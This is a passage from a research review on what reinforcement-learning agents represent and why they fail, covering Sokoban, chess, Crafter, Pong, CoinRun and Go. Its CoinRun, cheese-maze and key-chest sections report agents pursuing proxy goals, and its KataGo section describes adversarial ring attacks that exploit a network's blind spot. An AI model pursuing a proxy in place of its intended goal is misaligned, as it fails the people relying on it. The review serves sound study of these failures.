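Edits to the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. They seemed to work only where the new push wouldn't leave the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82.5% of cases. Edits to the agent's own planned direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, compared with more than 90% for the equivalent edits in Bush's handmade levels. Very strong edits made the agent act at random. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually found a better plan than the one they had imposed. The researchers suggest that editing one square leaves contradictory information on the others.

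The agent's behaviour is further evidence that it uses its plan. The agent loses 0.1 in reward with every step, yet it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly at the start of a level. During these circles, the decoded plan improved about 60% faster per step than at comparable moments. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced individual circles with the same number of idle steps, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Most of these circles probably helped the agent by giving it time to compute, which gained it more reward than it lost on the extra steps.

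### Channels that carry the plan

Some of the edits failed because of the probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the 2024 network by hand. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. A *channel* is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so the three layers have 96 channels. They identified 59 that carry parts of the plan and called them path channels. One, for example, is active on the squares from which the agent is going to push a box to the right.

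The earlier probes had given weight to these channels but also to others that merely correlated with them. Directly editing the path channels changed the agent's own movements in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. For boxes, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. Many of the remaining failures probably occurred because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box, when the channels for its own movements have no effect. An intervention based on a probe can therefore fail even when the network uses the quantity that the probe decodes.

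The researchers also erased what a group of channels had stored and let the network recompute those channels from the latest observation alone. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger effect did not come only from the larger number of channels.

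The plan grows through the weights that connect the channels. In a channel for pushes to the right, activity on one square spreads to the next square on the right, which is where a box would be after such a push. Other weights extend paths backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so another can replace it. If two paths lead from the same box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers cut the connections behind this competition in one level, both paths stayed active.

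These weights are part of a world model, since they encode where a box ends up after each action, and the network learned them from reward alone. The Sokoban network uses its learned dynamics to choose moves, whereas the dynamics that Letcher and colleagues extracted from their agents were useful only with an outside planner. The 2025 study found the same kinds of weights in four other training runs. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 allowed the agent to solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained on 10-by-10 boards (including the outer walls).

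The design of the network made this solution easier to find. Its internal grid has the same shape as the board, and the network applies the same weights to every square, so it only has to learn once what a push to the right does. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network without this recurrent design, and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. But they say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

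### Look-ahead in a chess network

McGrath and colleagues' probes suggested that AlphaZero's network looks at least one move ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela Chess Zero's network looks further ahead and whether this affects the move it chooses. They removed the program's tree search, so the network chose each move in a single pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer with a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares.

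The Leela network's training was further from reward-only than AlphaZero's, because the network learned through supervised training to match the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela. Those searches, like AlphaZero's, used the exact rules of chess. The network's input also lists, for each square, the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move.

In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and on the third move, counting both players' moves, a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight never goes to h4, but if the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect how likely it is to choose the knight move.

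To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for instance with one piece added or removed. They then copied the activations for a single square at a single layer from the altered run into the original. They used only alterations that affected Leela's choice a lot but a weaker network's choice little, to find differences that matter to look-ahead rather than to simple patterns both networks recognise.

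The researchers measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of all other moves. At layer 10, copying the activations for the third move's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's destination and the altered square, the square with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. In later layers, the important information was in the activations for the first move's destination instead.

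A single connection is responsible for part of this transfer. In an *attention head*, the network calculates 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers that determine how much information each square receives from the others. In one head, one of these numbers determines how much the first move's destination receives from the third's. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect.

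Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between, such as squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues stopped these heads from passing on information from the third move's destination. Blocking the heads for the piece that would arrive there lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This is evidence that the network uses connections matching the rules of chess to compute what a piece could do after a future move. A probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

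From 900,000 candidate puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so the puzzles were not typical chess positions. Many begin with a sacrifice, and the effects were weaker when the opponent did not reply by capturing the piece that had just moved. The experiments show that the network uses look-ahead in some difficult positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this behavior varies strongly with the position.

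### Comparing encoding and behaviour in Hex

We can also compare what a network encodes with how the agent plays, without changing any activations. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evaluation beyond Task Performance* for AlphaZero agents that play Hex. Players of Hex take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The researchers used probes to test which concepts the network encodes and behavioural tests to examine how the agent plays.

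A bridge is a standard pattern in which two stones of the same colour share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent plays in one of those cells, the player can still connect the stones by playing in the other. A probe could show that the network's activations distinguish bridges from similar patterns. A behavioural test would have the opponent play in one of the cells and check whether the agent takes the other. If the probe succeeded but the agent failed the behavioural test, the agent might not be using what it encodes.

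However, Lovering and colleagues also found that AlphaZero often wastes moves in Hex, likely because a win earns the same reward however long it takes. An agent that is certain to win has no reason to reply at once. Failing a behavioural test is therefore informative only if the agent needs the right reply to win. Passing both tests is not conclusive either, because the agent might choose its reply using information other than what the probe found.

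### Edited observations in Crafter

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) changed the input instead in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, an unreviewed preprint. Their agent plays Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode, and plus or minus 0.1 for each point of health it gains or loses. It has no memory and sees only part of its surroundings. The researchers trained it with PPO and tested its value network after 10 billion steps.

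Some achievements depend on others. The agent can't collect a diamond without an iron pickaxe, or iron without a stone pickaxe. For the diamond test, Naderi and colleagues took states in which the agent was about to collect its first diamond and made four versions of each, with or without the diamond and with or without the pickaxe. If the value network has learned the rule, it should give the highest value to the version with both. The table lists this and the other tests. The chance levels were calculated for this report and assume that the values are in random order.

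| Test | Order that counts as a success | States or pairs | Success rate | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond with iron pickaxe is worth more than the other three versions | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron | Iron with stone pickaxe is worth more than the other three versions | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Plant | A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Water | Nearby water adds value, and adds most when both health and the agent's water level are low | 9,473 | 82.25% | 23% |
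| Food | The same for a nearby cow and the agent's food level | 9,692 | 83.24% | 23% |
| Inventory | A late inventory lowers the value of both an early and a late state | 10,000 | 89.1% | 25% |

In the first two tests, the probability of the correct result by chance is 1/4, because each of four values is equally likely to be the highest. The inventory test also has a probability of 1/4, because two independent comparisons have to come out right. For water and food, a specific one of four differences has to be both the largest and positive, which has a probability of 1/4 × 15/16, or about 23%.

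All the results are far above chance, but chance is a weak baseline because an untrained network would not order each state's versions at random. The same edit would tend to shift the network's estimates in the same direction in every state, so the network could score close to 0 or 100% by luck.

A network could also pass the diamond test without having learned the rule. If it added 0.3 to its estimate for any visible diamond and 0.1 for an iron pickaxe, the version with both would always have the highest value. A better test would measure whether the diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues made this kind of comparison for water and found that, in 98.47% of the low-health states, it added more value when the agent's water level was low. Extra items in the inventory generally lower the estimates, which makes simple addition less likely for diamonds. The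 edits were also flawed because they removed a diamond by replacing it with stone, which the agent can also mine.

Even a perfect score would not count against the interface prediction. Training adjusts a value network to predict return, and a diamond that the agent can collect leads to more return than one it can't. An encoding that grouped states only by payoff would therefore also rank them correctly. The tests also do not show that the agent acts on these value estimates, which PPO uses only to train the policy. The findings come from one training run of one algorithm in one environment.

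### A cue for what remains

The inventory test revealed a shortcut. The value network has to estimate how much reward is still available, but it has no record of the agent's achievements. In ordinary play, the inventory is a good substitute, because an agent carrying an iron pickaxe has already earned the reward for making one. The network's estimates start high and fall towards zero as the agent collects items.

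To test the effect of the inventory alone, Naderi and colleagues took one state from 20% of the way through each episode and another from 80%, and swapped their inventories. The late inventory lowered the estimate for both states in 89.1% of episodes. The estimate for the early state should have risen, because the edit gave the agent better tools without marking any further achievements as complete, so it should have been able to earn more reward. The network could not have learned this in training, where better tools and more completed achievements always go together.

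In 69.0% of test episodes, the agent ended its run by walking into lava. This may not be another error of the same kind, although it looks like one. Lava ends the episode without a penalty, while an agent that slowly starves loses 0.1 for each point of health. In 99.2% of cases, the agent's food, water or energy was at 2 or below, out of a maximum of 9, just before it entered the lava. Losing a point of health and regaining it ten steps later also lowers the return by about 0.01, because the discount factor of 0.99 reduces the later reward. Ending the episode early is therefore the best policy once the agent has completed every achievement.

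The reward rule explains these states without the comparison to depression that Naderi and colleagues make. It doesn't fully explain the 64.2% of episodes without a diamond that also ended in lava, since the agent could still have earned a reward of 1. The agent's low estimates may have been correct if it was unlikely to find a diamond before starving. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and became much better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant.

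### Correct rules beside crude proxies

The Leela network also contains a rough rule that can override a more accurate calculation. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues. They removed the contributions of all layers after a given point and read off the move the network would have chosen there. In many puzzles, this gave the winning move at a middle or late layer, but the network's final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using the same kind of filter as Jenner's group.

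The network still looked ahead in these positions. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved, and interventions on the third move's destination had similar but somewhat smaller effects. The network's value output also favoured the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases. Yet the network chose another move, usually a quiet one instead of a sacrifice. Across the layers, its preferences shifted from attacking moves towards moves that protect its king and reduce the opponent's threats.

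Sandmann and colleagues then pushed the activations at layer 13 in a direction that reduced the weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more and lost 129 it had solved before. Random pushes helped much less. The result supports the idea that a preference for safety overrides look-ahead. But the same push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it may work partly by making the network more aggressive in general, which helps because the winning move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice.

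When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so the training objective did not favor the wrong moves. Such positions probably never came up in training. In the positions that did, safe moves were usually good, so training did little to correct the network's preference for them.

In Sokoban, the agent uses a proxy for path length. Each step reduces its reward, so it should prefer short routes, but its path channels do not record how long a route is. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues report that paths grow by a few squares per tick and that the agent tends to choose the first one to connect a box to a target. This is usually the shortest path, but the researchers exploited the mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The agent relies on this proxy even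 though the same network correctly represents where each push sends a box.

One network can contain both correct rules and crude proxies, and both can affect what it does. Even if an intervention shows that an agent uses an accurate encoding in some situations, the agent may not use it in others, especially if training never included cases where the rule and the proxy led to different actions.

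## Changed environments and the shortcuts they reveal

An agent that relies on a proxy loses no reward during training if the proxy always matches the correct rule, so researchers have to build cases where the two differ. They train an agent in the ordinary environment, change one feature, let the agent play the changed version without further training, and measure how far its return falls. Some changes affect a feature that should not matter, such as a colour. Others keep every object in place but break a correlation that held throughout training, as a different alga did for the pool robot.

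An agent may earn a lower return in a changed environment because the new version is harder for any player, or because the network responds badly to any unfamiliar picture. We can conclude that the agent relied on the changed feature only after ruling out both of these explanations.

The failure can still arise in different ways. The network may not encode the distinction that now matters, as the interface theory would predict. It may encode the distinction while its policy selects actions that serve a different goal, in which case the representation could be accurate. Or it may compute the relevant fact correctly in common states but incorrectly in rare ones, so that the representation is false over part of its range.

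### Easier versions of Atari games

If a change makes a game easier, difficulty cannot explain a fall in the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) applies this idea by testing agents on HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games. Most of the modifications simplify what the player sees or has to do, or change something that should not matter, such as a colour. The agents had trained only on the original games. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results from 30 episodes and three random seeds, which keeps a few extreme games from dominating.

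Agents trained with a range of algorithms and network designs scored far lower on simplified versions than on the originals. At least 128 people also took part, and their scores mostly did not drop.

One reply is that people also fail when a game changes in odd ways. The same study partly supports this: people did worse when the mazes in MsPacman changed, and slightly worse on a modified version of BankHeist. A player who has memorised a maze has an accurate representation of it but will still struggle in a new one. A lower score in a new maze is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, much weaker than a lower score after a change of colour.

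People also have years of experience with objects that remain the same objects when their colour or surroundings change. In effect, they have trained on far more tasks than an agent that has played one game. The human scores show that the modified games are not especially hard, but we can't tell from them whether the agents struggle because they were trained on reward or because they were trained on so little else.

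### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent is a simple program that keeps its paddle level with the ball, after a small delay. An agent can therefore estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, without looking at the ball.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered this shortcut while building agents whose decisions a person can read. These agents receive a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. Fixed functions calculate relations between objects, such as vertical distance, and a small network trained with PPO chooses actions from them. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, a series of simple tests. In the Pong example they examined, the tree selected moves based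 on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

To see how closely the opponent tracks the ball, they let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The correlation was 0.996. If the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156 pixels of the playing field, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels, and an estimate based on the opponent's paddle has a typical error of

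45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels.

The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an error of this size would rarely make the agent miss the ball. Delfosse and colleagues add that the ball flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle a more dependable cue.

They tested agents on two modified versions of the game. In one, the opponent's paddle is invisible but still plays. In the other, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. With the paddle invisible, the scores of both the readable agents and ordinary convolutional agents, which see the screen, fell to the level of random play. Several DQN agents had similar drops.

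The test with the invisible paddle is not conclusive by itself, because none of these agents had seen Pong with an object missing. The test with the idle opponent is cleaner, since all three objects remain visible and only the correlation breaks. Delfosse and colleagues cite both tests as evidence against *importance maps*, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Before the tests, these maps had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which made the agents seem to be playing for sensible reasons. A map can show that the ball affects the output, but not how it does so or whether the agent could play using the ball alone.

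The researchers fixed the readable agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects before training. It then learned to play both the original game and the version with the invisible paddle, so the ball gave it enough information to do well. In a separate experiment, they kept the original reward and added a second one for keeping the agent's paddle close to the ball's height. These agents did not depend on the opponent either. Under the original reward, the ball and the opponent's paddle were almost equally useful, and a small addition was enough to change which one the agent used.

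### Coins, cheese and keys

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles. The only reward is 10, for touching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

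In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent remains competent in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. In a failure of capability, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or dies.

Training gave the agent no information that could distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach the end". Suppose R is the actual reward and R′ is an invented one that pays 10 for reaching the end of the level. For every path τ through a training level,

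R(τ) = R′(τ).

An agent training on R′ would have received the same rewards for the same actions, and so would have made the same updates to its weights. As with the pool robot, more training of the same kind would not have helped, because none of the levels contained the separated states, in which reaching the coin and reaching the end require different moves.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents became much better at pursuing the coin when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. If an agent that always runs to the end missed half of those coins, it would lose 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 per level on average, or 1% of the maximum reward of 10. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the original experiment, found that spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

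*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent called ACE that kept learning in levels where the coin was in new places, but without any information about reward there. The paper reports that ACE went for the coin. The observations alone may therefore have helped it recognise that the coin and the end of the level were different things.

In a maze where a mouse has to find cheese, it took more variety in training to stop agents from relying on a shortcut. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The proxy may have lasted because heading for the corner would still have brought the mouse close to the cheese in training.

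In another maze, the training goal was a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designers intended, since the training reward did not distinguish colour from shape.

Agents can also learn to pursue a proxy that matches the reward only loosely. In a game of keys and chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. Keys come up more often than rewards do, which may make them easier to learn about. Like the inventory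 in Crafter, they were a good guide to reward only under training conditions.

The coin also made no discernible difference to the CoinRun agents' value estimates at any stage of a level. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output with and without a visible coin, using 950 images from different stages. The values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere.

The critic and the actor had learned different proxies. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the actor went through the wall in all 114 cases. Both had learned from the same reward in the same levels, so the reward did not determine a single goal or a single set of relevant features.

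The agents may not have ignored the coin completely. Even those always trained with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than the researchers calculated that a policy unable to see it would. *CoinRun* also discusses a small advantage of this kind, 3.63%, and suggests it may come only from better skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

### Surrounded rings in Go

The Atari and CoinRun agents failed when someone changed the game, but strong Go programs fail even under the ordinary rules, in positions that their training rarely produced. A Go player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it, so a large part of the game is judging which groups are safe.

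Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by self-play and search, as AlphaZero does, but it also learns to predict the opponent's next move and which player owns each point on the board, so it is not trained on reward alone. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

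The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the ring is lost. Against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, more than enough to be superhuman, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

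The adversary is otherwise a poor player, and amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the research team studied its games and learned to use the same strategy without help from a computer. The expert then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used rings to beat several other programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

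A fair comparison with people is difficult here too, because the adversary could query KataGo's network on any position and play it thousands of times, while KataGo could not learn from its defeats. Nobody has searched for a person's weaknesses in this way, and a person who had lost one ring would presumably watch out for the next. But people can easily teach a novice to defend a ring, so they do not seem to share this weakness.

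In December 2022, KataGo's developers began trying to repair this weakness by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which a ring was forming. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries against the improved networks. They also tried a more thorough repair. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the updated KataGo. The table shows how well ring attacks worked after each attempt.

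| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more of the same training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

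The last of these adversaries was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the network it defeated. Another adversary, which did not use a ring, beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games by inducing it to give away two stones for no benefit. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates do not apply to the KataGo networks of 2025 and 2026.

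Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional design by training a vision-transformer program to professional strength. Ring attacks beat that program too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause. If neither player in a training game exploits a ring, misjudging its safety does not lose the game, so training provides no signal to correct the error.

To find out where the error arises in the network, Wang and colleagues compared its activations for a position containing a ring with those for a position that differed only in one stone, which broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. KataGo's extra training on rings had changed the same channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

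This pattern suggests that the network computes something about the safety of groups and gets it wrong for rings. Tseng and colleagues instead write that Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes at all. The repaired networks' results support their view, because these networks handled familiar rings but lost to variants with different stones inside, which people find no harder to defend against. Each repair apparently taught the network to handle particular kinds of ring but gave it no general rule. The two accounts are compatible if the network has a general estimate of whether a group is safe but no general way to recognise when a ring makes that estimate wrong.

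### Parity in Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The full position is visible, and a perfect player needs only a short rule.

A player can find out who is winning by writing the size of each heap in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, use heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3 as an example position.

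| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three counts are even, so the player to move is losing. Suppose this player takes two counters from one of the heaps of 4. The heaps are now 1, 2, 2, 4 and 3, with one 1 in the fours column and three in the twos column. The opponent can take two counters from the remaining heap of 4, which leaves 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 and makes every count even again.

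The winning rule in Nim depends on *parity*, whether a number is odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn. Half a chessboard usually gives some indication of who is ahead, but a single binary digit in one Nim heap can switch a column's count between odd and even, so a player who cannot see that heap may learn nothing about the result from the others. A network that has combined most of the heaps correctly may therefore predict no better than one that has combined none, and training has no partial success to build on.

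Self-play adds a further difficulty because both players make mistakes early in training. The player who should have won often loses, so the network learns from wrong labels. According to Zhou and Riis, even a modest rate of wrong labels can leave a network no better than chance at determining the parity of moderately long strings of digits.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards of different sizes. It could play well on very small boards and near the end of a game, where it could search every continuation. On larger boards, its value network judged positions no better than random guessing, and its policy network gave the search no useful guidance. Changing the training settings helped little. They conclude that the method works for fewer than ten heaps, although they would have expected it to handle more than 50.

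The contrast with small boards fits their suggestion that the program memorises common positions. In their set-up, the heaps start at 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. Five heaps allow only 3,840 positions, while ten allow about 3.7 billion.

Zhou and Riis also distinguish two levels of mastery. A *champion* can win from the starting position, while an *expert* can find the right move in any position. A champion can avoid positions it does not understand unless its opponents force it into them. KataGo's strong record against people and its losses to ring attacks fit this distinction.

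The network's failure to represent an objective fact about Nim is poor evidence for the interface theory. As in chess, an interface would need only the result under best play and a move that secures it, and the network did not learn even that. Zhou and Riis attribute the failure mainly to the difficulty of learning parity with a neural network, so the failure is not specific to training on reward.

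### Telling the failures apart

It is rarely possible to tell which kind of failure has occurred from the return alone. For each case, the table gives the best-supported explanation and the probe evidence that would help confirm it.

| Case | Best-supported explanation | What a probe would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, readable agents | The ball's position is available, but the policy follows the opponent's paddle | Nothing further, since the ball's position is in the input list |
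| Pong, agents that see the screen | Reliance on the opponent's paddle, with the encoding of the ball unknown | Whether the ball's height is readable when the opponent stands still |
| CoinRun | The policy pursues the end of the level, with the encoding of the coin unknown | Whether late layers contain the coin's position when it is not at the end |
| KataGo | The safety of a group is miscomputed when the group forms a ring | Correct readings for ordinary groups and wrong ones for rings |
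| Nim, larger boards | The distinction between winning and losing positions is missing | Guessing-level accuracy for parity at every layer, on positions new to the probe |
| HackAtari | Probably different explanations for different games | A separate test for each changed feature |

A probe trained and tested on ordinary games can give a misleading result. In Pong, the opponent's paddle alone predicts the ball's height with an r² of about 0.99, so a probe could appear to find the ball's height in a network that encoded only the paddle. To rule this out, the researchers would have to test the probe with the idle opponent, when the paddle and ball are at different heights. Similarly, a probe for the coin in CoinRun could succeed on the training levels by finding the end wall.

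An agent trained on CoinRun may never have learned to pick out the coin, because it could succeed by running right. *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games* (Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much agents improved when they received simplified images with the objects already marked out. CoinRun was one of seven Procgen games in which seeing was relatively hard and learning from the reward was relatively easy. However, the measurement covers everything in the game, including the monsters, not just the coin.

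The frozen-encoder test suggested earlier could help settle the question. Researchers could take an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end, then train only the layers after its encoder on levels with randomly placed coins. If the agent quickly learned to collect the coins, and an agent with an untrained encoder did not, the original failure probably came from the goal the policy pursued.

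Behaviour can also provide evidence that a policy pursues something other than the rewarded goal. Langosco and colleagues compared whether an agent's path through a small grid was better explained by seeking some goal square, not necessarily the rewarded one, or by following an arbitrary rule with no goal. The probability of the goal-seeking explanation was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's location in training, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it depends on which goals the researchers consider. It also does not show whether an agent that heads for the wrong square has any record of where the right one is.

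Researchers could train a probe on KataGo to estimate how many empty points adjoin a group, which determines how close the group is to capture. They could test the probe on pairs of positions with the same number of stones and adjoining empty points, where the stones form a ring in one position and an open chain in the other. If the probe's estimates were accurate for chains but too high for rings, the error would be in the network's count. If they were accurate for both, the error would be in how later layers use the count. Researchers could also correct a wrong count inside the network and test whether KataGo then defends the ring.

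## Comparing reward with prediction as a training objective

The agents that followed the wrong paddle or ran past the coin were trained on reward, but reward may not have caused these failures. To find out, we would need to compare these agents with networks trained on another objective, and prediction is the obvious choice. A predictive network learns to forecast its next observation and is corrected on every part of the forecast, whether or not that part affects reward. To isolate the effect of the objective, the networks would need to have the same design, experience and amount of training, and few comparisons come close to this.

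### Two ways of learning from reward

Even among methods that learn from reward, different methods can produce different representations. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares DQN, which learns action values, with PPO, which mainly adjusts the policy directly. It tests for two kinds of *invariance*, meaning pairs of states that a network encodes alike.

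Both kinds appear in a four-square grid adapted from their paper. The goal is the top-right square, entering it earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Square | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | right (up is equally good) | 0.9 |
| Top left | right | 1 |
| Bottom right | up | 1 |

Suppose we reflect the grid across the diagonal through the goal, and swap "up" with "right" and "down" with "left". This is a symmetry of the decision problem, because every move still leads to the matching square and earns the same reward. It pairs the top left square with the bottom right one. Bisimulation would distinguish these squares, because moving up reaches the goal from the bottom right but hits a wall from the top left.

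A symmetry of action instead pairs states in which the policy takes the same action. If the policy goes right from the bottom-left square, this symmetry pairs that square with the top-left one.

Halvagal and colleagues trained a DQN agent and a PPO agent on images of a maze with six successive forks. The agents' networks had the same design up to their output layers, and both learned to solve the maze. DQN's activations were much more similar for pairs of states related by the decision problem's symmetry, while PPO's were much more similar for pairs with the same best action. Only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were also related by the symmetry, so overlap between the two groups cannot explain PPO's pattern.

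The agents also differed in their data, because DQN learns from stored experience and PPO from recent experience. To separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, the researchers trained a third agent with SARSA, which learns action values from the current policy's behaviour. Its activations resembled DQN's, which is good evidence that the objective matters, although the SARSA agent needed a smaller maze and extra rewards for approaching the goal.

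DQN's encoding looks more faithful to the structure of the maze, but it may be an interface, because symmetric states always have the same value. Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that in this maze a good encoding of value coincides with the symmetry. To separate the two, they would have to compare states that have equal values but aren't symmetric. DQN encoded symmetric states similarly but not identically. It can't have merged all of them completely, because 38% of the pairs require different actions.

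The researchers then tested transfer between three Atari games, Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong, by training each agent on one game for 10 million steps and then on another. Early in the second game, prior training had raised DQN's score in five of the six pairings and lowered PPO's in five of six. The evidence is weak, because there were only three runs per condition and one of DQN's gains was only 0.01 points. DQN's one loss, from 11.8 to 5.9 in Pong after training on Space Invaders, was also larger than any of its gains. Halvagal and colleagues point out that the mirror symmetry changes direction between Space Invaders and Pong, but it also changes between Breakout and Pong, where DQN gained slightly. They call the link between symmetry and transfer a correlation.

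### Reading the state of Atari games

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) compared reward with prediction more directly in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. They used the source code of 22 games to find where each game stores facts such as the position of a ball or the number of lives left, then trained linear probes to read these facts from several networks with the same basic encoder. The table gives the average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. All the frames came from games played by trained PPO agents.

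| Source of the features | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None: always guess the most common value | 0.11 |
| PPO agent trained on reward | 0.27 |
| Untrained network | 0.38 |
| Network trained to predict the next frame's pixels | 0.54 |
| ST-DIM, a self-supervised method | 0.62 |
| Network trained on the correct answers | 0.78 |

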